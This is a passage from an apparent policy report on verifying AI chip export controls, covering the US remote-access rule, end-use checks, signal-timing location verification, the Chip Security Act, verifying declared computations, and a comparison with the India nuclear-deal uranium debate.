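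TPP measures speed, so the threshold apparently does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H200s for a week would exceed it, but one that rented 700 for five years would not, even though it would receive more than 180 times as much computation. A limit on total operations would avoid this problem, but officials would need a reliable record of use instead of a count of chips.

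The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H200s each would have about 7.9 million TPP per site, below the threshold. If the operator linked them and let a Chinese customer use both, their combined 15.8 million TPP would exceed the threshold.

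A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of twenty unrelated providers, giving it 14,000 chips without any single data centre crossing the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on chips scattered across so many sites. It could more easily use them to answer customers' questions, generate training data or run many small experiments, since none of these needs all the chips to work together.

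The new requirement seems not to cover data centres in the United States, since their chips have never left the country. If so, a Chinese company could rent computing from a data centre there, where US authorities have much stronger powers to investigate.

#### Later changes and existing customers

The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys 5,000 chips for local customers and two years later decides to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer, whoever makes the change needs a licence, whether that is the operator, the owner or someone else. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

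Like paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66, the American rule continues to apply when the item changes owners. But it does not require every later owner to report that it has the chips, so a government official trying to locate the 5,000 chips may have to trace them from one company's records to the next.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily retrieve the chips they already own, so it threatens their future supply. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

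#### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network shows next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception may be reasonable, but it makes compliance depend on what the chips compute. A Chinese social-media company could rent 10,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. The number of chips, their location and the customer's name would stay the same. The provider would have to monitor the work closely to detect the misuse, or else rely on the customer's description of it. The nuclear system had the same weakness with misuse of reactors, although a reactor can make only a limited number of things.

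#### Countries with a high risk of diversion

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

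The monthly reports could give BIS a fuller record of large American companies' chips in those countries. But the requirements depend on who owns the chips, even when the chips are identical. A Singaporean firm needs a licence to import the same machines that a nearby American competitor can import with a report. The IAEA's rules for a reactor do not depend on the nationality of the company that runs it.

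BIS relies heavily on companies to apply the remote-access rule. It expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. BIS could make visits by officials a condition of a particular licence, but a data centre that never applies for a licence will not have agreed to any visits.

Host governments face possible penalties even though they have made no commitments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. These threats give a government a reason to police its own data centres, but they do not authorise American inspectors to enter them.

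*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The government put the rule into force before inviting comments for 60 days, so its details could still change.

### End-use checks

BIS mainly verifies compliance abroad through end-use checks. An American official visits a foreign company to confirm that it is a genuine business, that an exported item is where it should be, and that the company is using the item as declared. These visits are either pre-licence checks, made before BIS decides on an application, or post-shipment verifications, made after delivery.

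Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carry out many of these visits. Commercial staff at embassies and agents who travel from the United States carry out others. In the mid-2020s BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for several years a single officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Oceania.

BIS and its partners completed more than 1,000 checks a year in the early 2020s, but most had nothing to do with AI. The same officers check machine tools, aircraft parts, laboratory equipment and many other goods. They cannot visit every data centre regularly, so they have to choose the cases that look most suspicious or important.

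#### Why the host government has to agree

American officials have no legal authority in another country, so even when a licence obliges the buyer to accept a visit, the host government may refuse a visa, delay the visit or insist on attending. In China, Ministry of Commerce officials arrange and accompany the visits under a 2004 understanding with the United States.

A safeguards agreement establishes the inspectors' rights before anyone suspects a breach. But BIS often has to obtain the host government's cooperation for a particular visit, when that government may already know which company the Americans suspect.

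#### What BIS does after a refusal

In October 2022 BIS adopted a timetable for cases in which a foreign government prevents a check on a company. If the check has not taken place 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS can begin to place the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS can begin to move the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for many or all American goods, which BIS often refuses.

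This policy had some early effect. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the Chinese government allowed checks. It moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia continued to block checks. The threat evidently worked better on China, whose companies still wanted American goods, than on Russia, which was already under extensive sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine and had less trade left to lose.

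The timetable is slow compared with AI training. The two periods add up to 120 days, but the cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a very large training run in about 72 days. A government could delay the visit until the training had finished, then admit the inspectors and avoid the Entity List.

An official who visits promptly can count chips, compare serial numbers and ask for records, but cannot tell from the chips what they computed last month. Location tracking, which the Chip Security Act would require, could reduce the number of visits needed to find missing chips, but it would not reveal what the chips had been used to compute.

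### The American conditions compared with INFCIRC/66

The United States can change its conditions much faster than a safeguards agreement can be changed, because BIS can amend its regulations without the buyer's consent. It could therefore lower a TPP threshold when developers find ways to train models with less computation. This would prevent an importing state from keeping an outdated inspection scale.

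The same power makes the conditions less dependable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued worldwide controls on advanced chips, announced that it would not enforce them, opened a route for H200 sales to China and restricted remote access. A foreign government that invests in a data centre cannot know which terms will apply a few years later. By contrast, the safeguards agreement for a reactor binds the supplier and the IAEA as well as the importing state.

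The checks also give other countries little evidence. BIS publishes its regulations and lists of approved users and restricted companies, but American law generally keeps licence applications confidential. BIS issues no equivalent of the IAEA's yearly conclusion, such as a regular finding that the chips in a named data centre remained in permitted use. Japan or India might trust an American assurance about chips in China, or suspect that trade or politics had influenced it, but neither could examine the evidence.

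The table compares INFCIRC/66 with the three American arrangements whose terms are public.

| | INFCIRC/66 agreement | Approved data centre, 2024 terms | H200 licence for China | November 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The state | The data centre's operator, perhaps with assurances from its government | The exporter, relying partly on the buyer | Licence applicants only; everyone else must simply obey the rule |
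| To whom | The IAEA, and often the supplier state | The US government | The US government | The US government |
| Who inspects | IAEA inspectors | US officials, under the operator's agreement | A private US laboratory before export; afterwards, US officials only if China allows a check | Companies screen their customers; US officials may visit if the host government agrees |
| What the terms forbid | Any military purpose | Weapons-related and other uses barred by US export rules; unauthorised transfers | Military and weapons uses; access by prohibited users; some transfers of trained models | Unlicensed provision of more than 12 million TPP to companies based in listed countries, except for recommender systems |
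| How long the terms last | Under the 1973 policy, while the state uses the supplied items, and longer for nuclear material | Until the chips no longer need a licence for that country, unless BIS ends the approval earlier | The rule sets no common period | While the rule remains in force and covers the chips |
| What the public can see | Most agreements, lists of safeguarded facilities and a yearly conclusion | The approved company, its sites and the types of item it may receive | The general conditions, but not individual applications | The rule, but not individual applications |

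## Checking where exported chips are and what they compute

An inspector of exported chips needs to know where they are, who is using them and what they are computing. Avellar and Grunewald call these end-location, end-user and end-use checks. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the others. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American infrastructure that helps Chinese models spread. Chips that serve these models may be where the exporter sent them, and the data centre's customers may all be companies that American rules allow.

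Methods for locating chips are close to routine use, but methods for verifying what they compute have worked only on a small scale. Evidence about who uses the chips comes mostly from ordinary business records.

### How many chips smugglers have taken

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at about 100,000. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives the think tank's range as tens of thousands to one million, depending on the assumptions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That would fill 28 clusters of 16,000 chips, the size in the earlier training example, but Tavenner equates it with only one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

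Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in an interview that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. These set a minimum for the total, and researchers have to estimate how much smuggling remains hidden. For example, 50,000 chips in known schemes would imply a total of 100,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden and 500,000 if 90 percent is.

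More is known about how chips are smuggled into China than about how many are. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely pathways, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

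American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can expose one smuggling route, but it cannot replace regular checks on chips after a data centre has installed them.

### Counting a sample of the chips

The simplest regular check is an inventory. The exporter records each chip's serial number, and an inspector later checks the serial numbers in the data centre against that list. Inspectors can save work by putting numbered, tamper-evident seals on closed cabinets and checking only the seals on the next visit. Seals suit a warehouse better than a working data centre, where technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts.

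Inspectors do not have to read every number. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing and the inspectors check 300 entries from the list at random. Each missing chip has a 97 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all 100 escape is about

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. With the same sample of 300, their chances depend heavily on how many chips are missing:

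| Chips missing from 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the site if the share of missing chips stays the same. If 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre with 100,000, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But a theft of 100 chips is much more likely to go unnoticed at a site this large than at a smaller one, because they are only 0.1 percent of the total.

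This calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the operator cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose, and that the inspectors recognise every gap. If smugglers leave convincing fakes behind and inspectors spot only half the fakes they examine, the chance of finding at least one fake falls from 95 to 78 percent.

The operator must also be unable to fill the gaps with chips from elsewhere before the visit. A company with two data centres could show the same chips at both, unless inspectors visit them on the same day or compare the serial numbers on the two sites' lists.

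Missing chips do not prove smuggling, because chips fail, and at a large site 1 percent of them might be away for repair at any time. The operator would need to report repairs before the inspection. Otherwise, it could claim afterwards that every missing chip was away for repair.

### Timing a signal

An inspector can also check a chip's location over the internet. A trusted "landmark" server, whose location the inspector knows, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server measures how long the exchange takes and calculates

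maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 kilometres. The real distance is usually shorter again, because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay. But an inspector who suspects a well-funded government should use 1,500 kilometres, since radio links can carry a signal at almost the full speed of light.

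Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The nearest part of China likely to host a large data centre, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be closer than that, so it is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia, Jakarta or southern Vietnam. Replies to several landmark servers narrow down the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

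An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. If a smuggler in China delays the replies, the area where the chip could be becomes huge. AI Frontiers suggests regulators could treat such a result as a warning of tampering.

The method can tell countries apart but not buildings. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, though at that range it may not distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia. Inspectors would still have to visit to establish that 50,000 chips had stayed in one named data centre.

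#### Attacks on the key

A smuggler might put a decoy computer in Malaysia to reply on behalf of a chip in China. The decoy cannot sign the random number without the chip's secret key, and forwarding the number to China and back takes too long. But if the smuggler can extract the key, the decoy can sign the number itself, and the chip will appear to be in Malaysia.

The key is difficult to extract because it is part of the chip, but a government with a good laboratory might manage it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Inspectors would need to know whether the method stays accurate across hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips as they age and heat up.

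#### Cost and present use

Transformer reports an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. If the system covered one million chips, that would be at most $12.50 a year per chip, while advanced AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips with rented Google servers. Their test showed that the timing works, which is easier than showing that the method can withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

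Nvidia has begun to use something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software combines server data with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

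### CSET's comparison of location checks

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether each available method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timed signals ("ping-based location verification") met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Yes |
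| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program reports which chips the owner has | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Satellite signals give the location | No |
| Network mapping | The networks around the chip suggest its location | No |
| Timed signals | Signal delays limit the chip's distance from trusted servers | Yes |

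All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. GPS, for example, can locate a phone to within a few metres, but AI Frontiers points out that its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and that an attacker can fake them.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This is not very surprising, because once the servers are running, another signal check costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires more travel and staff time.

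Despite this result, Feldgoise warned that timed signals have serious limitations, and described physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. A missing reply might mean that the chip is in China, broken or unplugged, and somebody has to visit to find out which. Location checks would also make smuggling more expensive, but CSET considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

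CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. An agreement with a state outside a comprehensive treaty could sensibly combine frequent timed signals, to show that the chips have not left for another region, with occasional visits, to establish which building they are in.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives a few days later. One of the House sponsors offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

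This version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that a company exports or later transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to another country that the Commerce Secretary names. The options are:

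- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a trusted company, normally an American one, that keeps continuous control of the chips
- timed signals from a trusted server
- any other method that gives the Secretary significant confidence

The Commerce Department would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This record would be the closest American counterpart to the IAEA's inventory of safeguarded items. The final rule could also require reports of tampering or failed checks.

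The text applies to exports and transfers, so a chip already abroad that stays with its owner would apparently need no mechanism. The initial study must cover chips illegally "diverted or accessed", but the compulsory mechanism only has to detect diversion, so a Chinese company's secret use of chips in Malaysia would not necessarily trigger it.

The bill does not direct the Secretary to require a remote off switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to the hardware. The Secretary could waive the requirements if foreign chips became so plentiful that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American companies. Suppliers would also have less leverage then, because buyers could turn to those foreign chips.

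#### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software at neoclouds makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though the software may not be secure enough to satisfy the bill.

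The industry also argues that foreign customers may distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a timed signal reveals only a chip's approximate region and nothing about its data or computations. This is a good answer to the worry about privacy, but customers may still distrust the chips for fear of hidden functions, even if the published method is harmless.

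Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the separate problem that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Two chips in Singapore would look the same on a map even if an American firm used one to serve local customers and a middleman linked to China used the other to train models. The objection is correct, but location checks are still worth having, because an official who does not know where a chip is has little hope of finding out who uses it.

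Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman also criticises its long deadlines. As introduced, the bill gave the government 180 days to act. The later version allows a year and begins with a study, much as industry groups had asked in a July 2025 letter.

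As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, had given the last approval needed. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one becomes law at the end of December and keeps the June timetable, the final rule will be due by the end of 2027.

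### Customer records and metering

To find out who is using a chip in a data centre, an inspector would start with the cloud provider's files. The provider needs a customer's name and payment details to send a bill, and it records how many chips the customer used and for how long. Its security logs show which accounts connected and when.

Before it delivers any chips, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose who their customers are and how much computing power each one needs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. Inspectors could compare these lists with later billing records to see whether a company did what it had planned.

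But the customer named on a contract may not be the real user. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a company it sets up in Singapore, or pay an existing company to rent them and pass on the password. The provider can ask about ownership and look for unusual payments, but it has a commercial reason not to investigate too closely when a customer pays on time. The US remote-access rule gives it a reason to investigate more, since it risks penalties and the loss of future chips.

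Billing records can also limit how much computation a customer could have performed. At the chip speed used in earlier examples, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a very large training run from 2024 would take

4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours.

A customer who rented 2,000 chips for 30 days would have used 1.44 million chip-hours, or about 5 percent of that total. Even if the customer used the chips two or three times as efficiently, this would be far too little computing time for the training run. An inspector could establish this without seeing the customer's model or data.

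The calculation works less well when a customer has several accounts or rents from several companies. Each provider sees only its own share, so someone has to add up their records. Metering can also show only that a customer had enough computing power for a forbidden training run, not what the customer did with it.

Chips that a buyer owns produce no rental bill. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing more exports of chips with approved security features, which could include location checks and built-in metering. A meter inside the chip could count operations and report the total without revealing the data being processed. But the owner would have years to try to tamper with it, and a false reading would be harder to notice than a missing chip.

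### Why use is harder to verify than presence

An inspector who misses a chip on one visit can look again, because a chip normally stays in the same data centre from one day to the next. But a computation may finish before the inspector arrives, and the operator can load a different program in minutes, overwriting the old data in the chip's memory.

An operator needs much longer to change a reactor's use than a chip's, because the reactor's fuel is heavy and radioactive and has to be moved. The fuel's mixture of isotopes also depends on how long it was in the reactor. Inspectors can measure that mixture months or years later as a record of the fuel's use, but a chip keeps no such record.

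Permitted and forbidden computations also look alike. A translation model and a model for planning military operations can use the same arithmetic on the same number of chips. They differ in their training data and the developer's intended use.

It is somewhat easier to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. During training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and work at a steady rate. When a company runs a finished model, small groups of chips can work separately, and demand rises and falls during the day. A cloud provider can see these differences in network traffic and power use.

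Traffic between chips has become a less reliable way to distinguish training from serving customers. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and adjusting its parameters according to the results, so the chips spend much of that time generating answers, as they do for paying customers. A developer who wanted to hide a training run could also change the timing of the traffic or send meaningless data between chips. Traffic patterns can help inspectors decide which computations to investigate, but they are weak evidence that nothing forbidden is happening.

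### Checking a declared computation

A more ambitious approach is to have the developer declare its computations and prove that the declaration is true. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters during training. The developer would keep enough information to show inspectors how training had produced those parameters. Regulators would track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly accumulate enough to train a large model elsewhere.

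Inspectors could test the developer's account by repeating parts of the training. If they started from the same parameters and used the same data, they should get the same result. They would need to repeat only a sample. Suppose a developer divided a training run into 10,000 segments and falsified 100 of them. Repeating 300 segments chosen at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified segment, provided that they could recognise a false result.

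That check would still take a lot of computation. Repeating 3 percent of a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about five weeks on 1,000 chips. Different types of chip can also round numbers differently, and these tiny differences grow as training continues. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) overcame this problem in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by recording how one chip rounded its results and making the other round the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, and a model with 400 billion is more than 3,000 times as large.

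#### Keeping the model and data secret

A developer would not want to give inspectors its model and training data. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such proofs for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and need many training steps, so the method is not yet practical for them.

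Confidential computing is much faster. The processor runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and issues a signed statement identifying the program. Inspectors could approve a checking program in advance, and the developer could give it access to the model inside the protected area. The program would report only whether the computation matched the declaration. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data-centre chips since the H100, mainly to protect customers' data from cloud companies.

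Inspectors would have to trust the hardware, and a government that owns the machine could attack it in a laboratory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) discusses two approaches to verifiable confidential computing. Even under pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty of verification, it concludes that there are workable ways to check international agreements. It also recommends investing early, because better tools would reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

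Checking that chips are running a declared model is easier than checking how the model was trained. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with those from a trusted copy that uses the same random choices. Small arithmetic differences occur even when a provider runs the declared model, but the method could almost perfectly detect a secret switch to a more compressed version using only 300 tokens of output, or a couple of paragraphs. If a data centre's operator claimed to serve one approved model, inspectors could use this method to test a random sample of the model's answers.

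#### Looking for computations that nobody declared

An accurate declaration may be incomplete. A developer could prove every detail of a permitted training run and still use the same chips for a forbidden one at other times. Inspectors would need to account for all the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors try to account for all the material in a plant.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Its declared computations account for 6.5 million. The remaining 700,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 10²⁴ operations, or 2.5 percent of the very large training run. Repairs and idle time could easily explain a gap of that size. But if the same gap appeared every month for a year, the gaps would add up to 30 percent of the run.

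An operator could also hide a computation by exaggerating how much time a permitted one needs. Inspectors could help detect this by repeating a sample of the permitted computation and timing it. An independent record of the chips' activity, from meters or monitors on the network cables, would strengthen their evidence. Engineers would still have to build this equipment and have skilled attackers test it before two hostile governments could rely on it.

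### Rented chips and owned chips

A supplier can learn more about a chip, and do more about misuse, if it rents the chip out than if it sells it:

| | Chips rented from a cloud provider | Chips the user owns |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The provider installs the chips and knows where they are | Inspectors need visits or timed signals |
| User | The provider has contracts, payment records and account logs | Inspectors depend on the owner's records |
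| Computation | The provider can measure chip-hours, power use and network traffic | The owner controls the measurements unless the chip has a secure meter |
| Response to misuse | The provider can end access within minutes | The supplier can refuse future sales, but the owner keeps the chips |

These advantages depend on who the provider is. If a Chinese cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents chips to a Chinese developer, the US government has no friendly provider to ask for records. An American provider would be easier to question, though its records are not independent evidence either. Inspectors could compare them with electricity bills and data from the chip manufacturer, which the provider does not fully control.

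Confidential computing can weaken a provider's evidence of what its chips are doing as well as strengthen it. If only the customer chooses the program and receives the signed statement, the provider may be unable to see how the chips are being used. A supplier that wanted evidence of use would have to require the customer to share the statement with inspectors.

Renting also avoids an obstacle that nuclear inspectors always face, which is needing the inspected government's permission to enter its territory. If a government that bars foreign inspectors from its own data centres rents computing power in another country, inspectors need permission only from the provider and the host government. The supplier could then check part of that government's AI development, but only while the computation was running, because closing the account afterwards would not recover a model that the customer had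 already downloaded.

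## Whether supplied chips free domestic ones for unchecked uses

A state that imports chips under inspection may already have uninspected chips of its own. Suppose it has 100 units of domestic computing power, of which civilian companies use 70 and the military uses 30. It then imports 50 inspected units for the companies. If the companies need no more computing than before, they can move 50 units of work to the imported chips and give 50 domestic units to the military.

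| | Domestic units in civilian use | Imported units in civilian use | Units in military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the imports | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| After the imports | 20 | 50 | 80 |

The military now has 80 units instead of 30. Inspectors find no breach, because every imported chip is in its declared place doing civilian work. The switch is possible because the chips are fungible. Unlike a formal substitution under INFCIRC/66, it brings no domestic chips under safeguards.

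The companies may well want more computing once they can get it, and then fewer domestic chips become available:

domestic units freed = imported units − growth in civilian use

The result cannot fall below zero or exceed the 70 domestic units that the companies had to begin with.

| Growth in civilian use | Domestic units freed | Units in military use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 |
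| 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 30 |

The supplier delivered 50 units, so it knows that the imports freed at most 50 domestic chips for unchecked uses. Inspecting the imported chips will not show whether the true number is 50 or zero.

### The dispute over India's uranium

American experts argued over the same problem when the United States and India agreed to resume nuclear trade. Under its separation plan, India would open eight more domestic power reactors to inspection and could then buy foreign uranium for them. Critics said these purchases would free Indian uranium for weapons. Some expected India, which was producing enough material for six to ten bombs a year, to begin producing enough for several dozen.

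Four physicists, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), made the most detailed version of this case in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*. They estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year: 430 for power reactors, 35 for the weapons reactors CIRUS and Dhruva, and 10 for enrichment. Its mines produced less than 300 tonnes. India was covering the difference from an old stockpile that would run out by 2007.

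With the deal, India could import about 300 tonnes of uranium a year for the inspected reactors. If it also opened a planned mine at Nalgonda, it would have 450 to 500 tonnes a year of its own uranium for uninspected plants that needed roughly 375. That would leave a surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes a year after 2014.

India could use the surplus uranium in an uninspected power reactor. If the operator removed the fuel early, a reactor generating 220 megawatts of electricity could make 150 to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, six to eight times what India was then producing. But the reactor would use 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32, and the surplus would cover only about half of the extra 190 tonnes. In a July 2006 draft, Mian and colleagues estimated the likely gain from using power reactors this way at 60 to 100 kilograms.

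At least one prominent Indian strategist, K. Subrahmanyam, saw the same opportunity. The former head of India's National Security Advisory Board advised India to classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons-grade plutonium production" (quoted in Kimball 2006, *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity*).

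#### Tellis's reply

Ashley Tellis, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who also advised the State Department on the deal, answered the critics in *Atoms for War?* (2006), arguing that India already had enough uranium for any arsenal it was likely to want. He put its reasonably assured reserves at 54,636 tonnes, or about 41,000 after losses in mining and processing, and compared them with what India's reactors would need over their remaining lives.

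| How India uses its reactors | Uranium needed (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Power reactors make only electricity; research reactors make weapons plutonium | 14,640–14,790 |
| The eight uninspected power reactors also use a quarter of their cores for weapons plutonium | 26,381–35,690 |
| The eight make nothing but weapons plutonium (weapons reactors only) | 56,098–90,854 |

By Tellis's estimate, the middle option would give India enough plutonium for more than 2,000 additional weapons without any imports. Only the last option exceeds the reserves, and he thought it impractical. The refuelling machines would have to run at about five times their normal rate; at the normal rate, the reactors would lose about 85 percent of their electricity output. He also pointed out that India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than its plants could handle, which suggested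 that it did not want the largest possible arsenal.

Tellis counted the uranium India had in the ground, while his critics counted how much it could mine in a year. Kimball accepted that the reserves existed but denied that India could exploit them fast enough. Tellis acknowledged a shortage, which he blamed on spending decisions in the early 1990s, and expected new mines and mills to end it within several years. The critics' measure was better for the near term because reactors can use only uranium that has already been mined.

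Tellis had a stronger argument, based on yearly uranium needs. The two weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, needed only 31 to 38 tonnes a year, against 478 for the power reactors. If India's government put weapons first, it could fuel both weapons reactors from its existing mines and let the power stations run short. More uranium would not have helped CIRUS and Dhruva, because he had already assumed in his calculation that they ran at high capacity.

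Imports therefore mattered mainly to a larger programme. India would otherwise have had to give up electricity to make much more plutonium, but with imports there would "no longer be a trade-off" between the two, according to the Arms Control Association's *Wrong Ends, Means, and Needs*.

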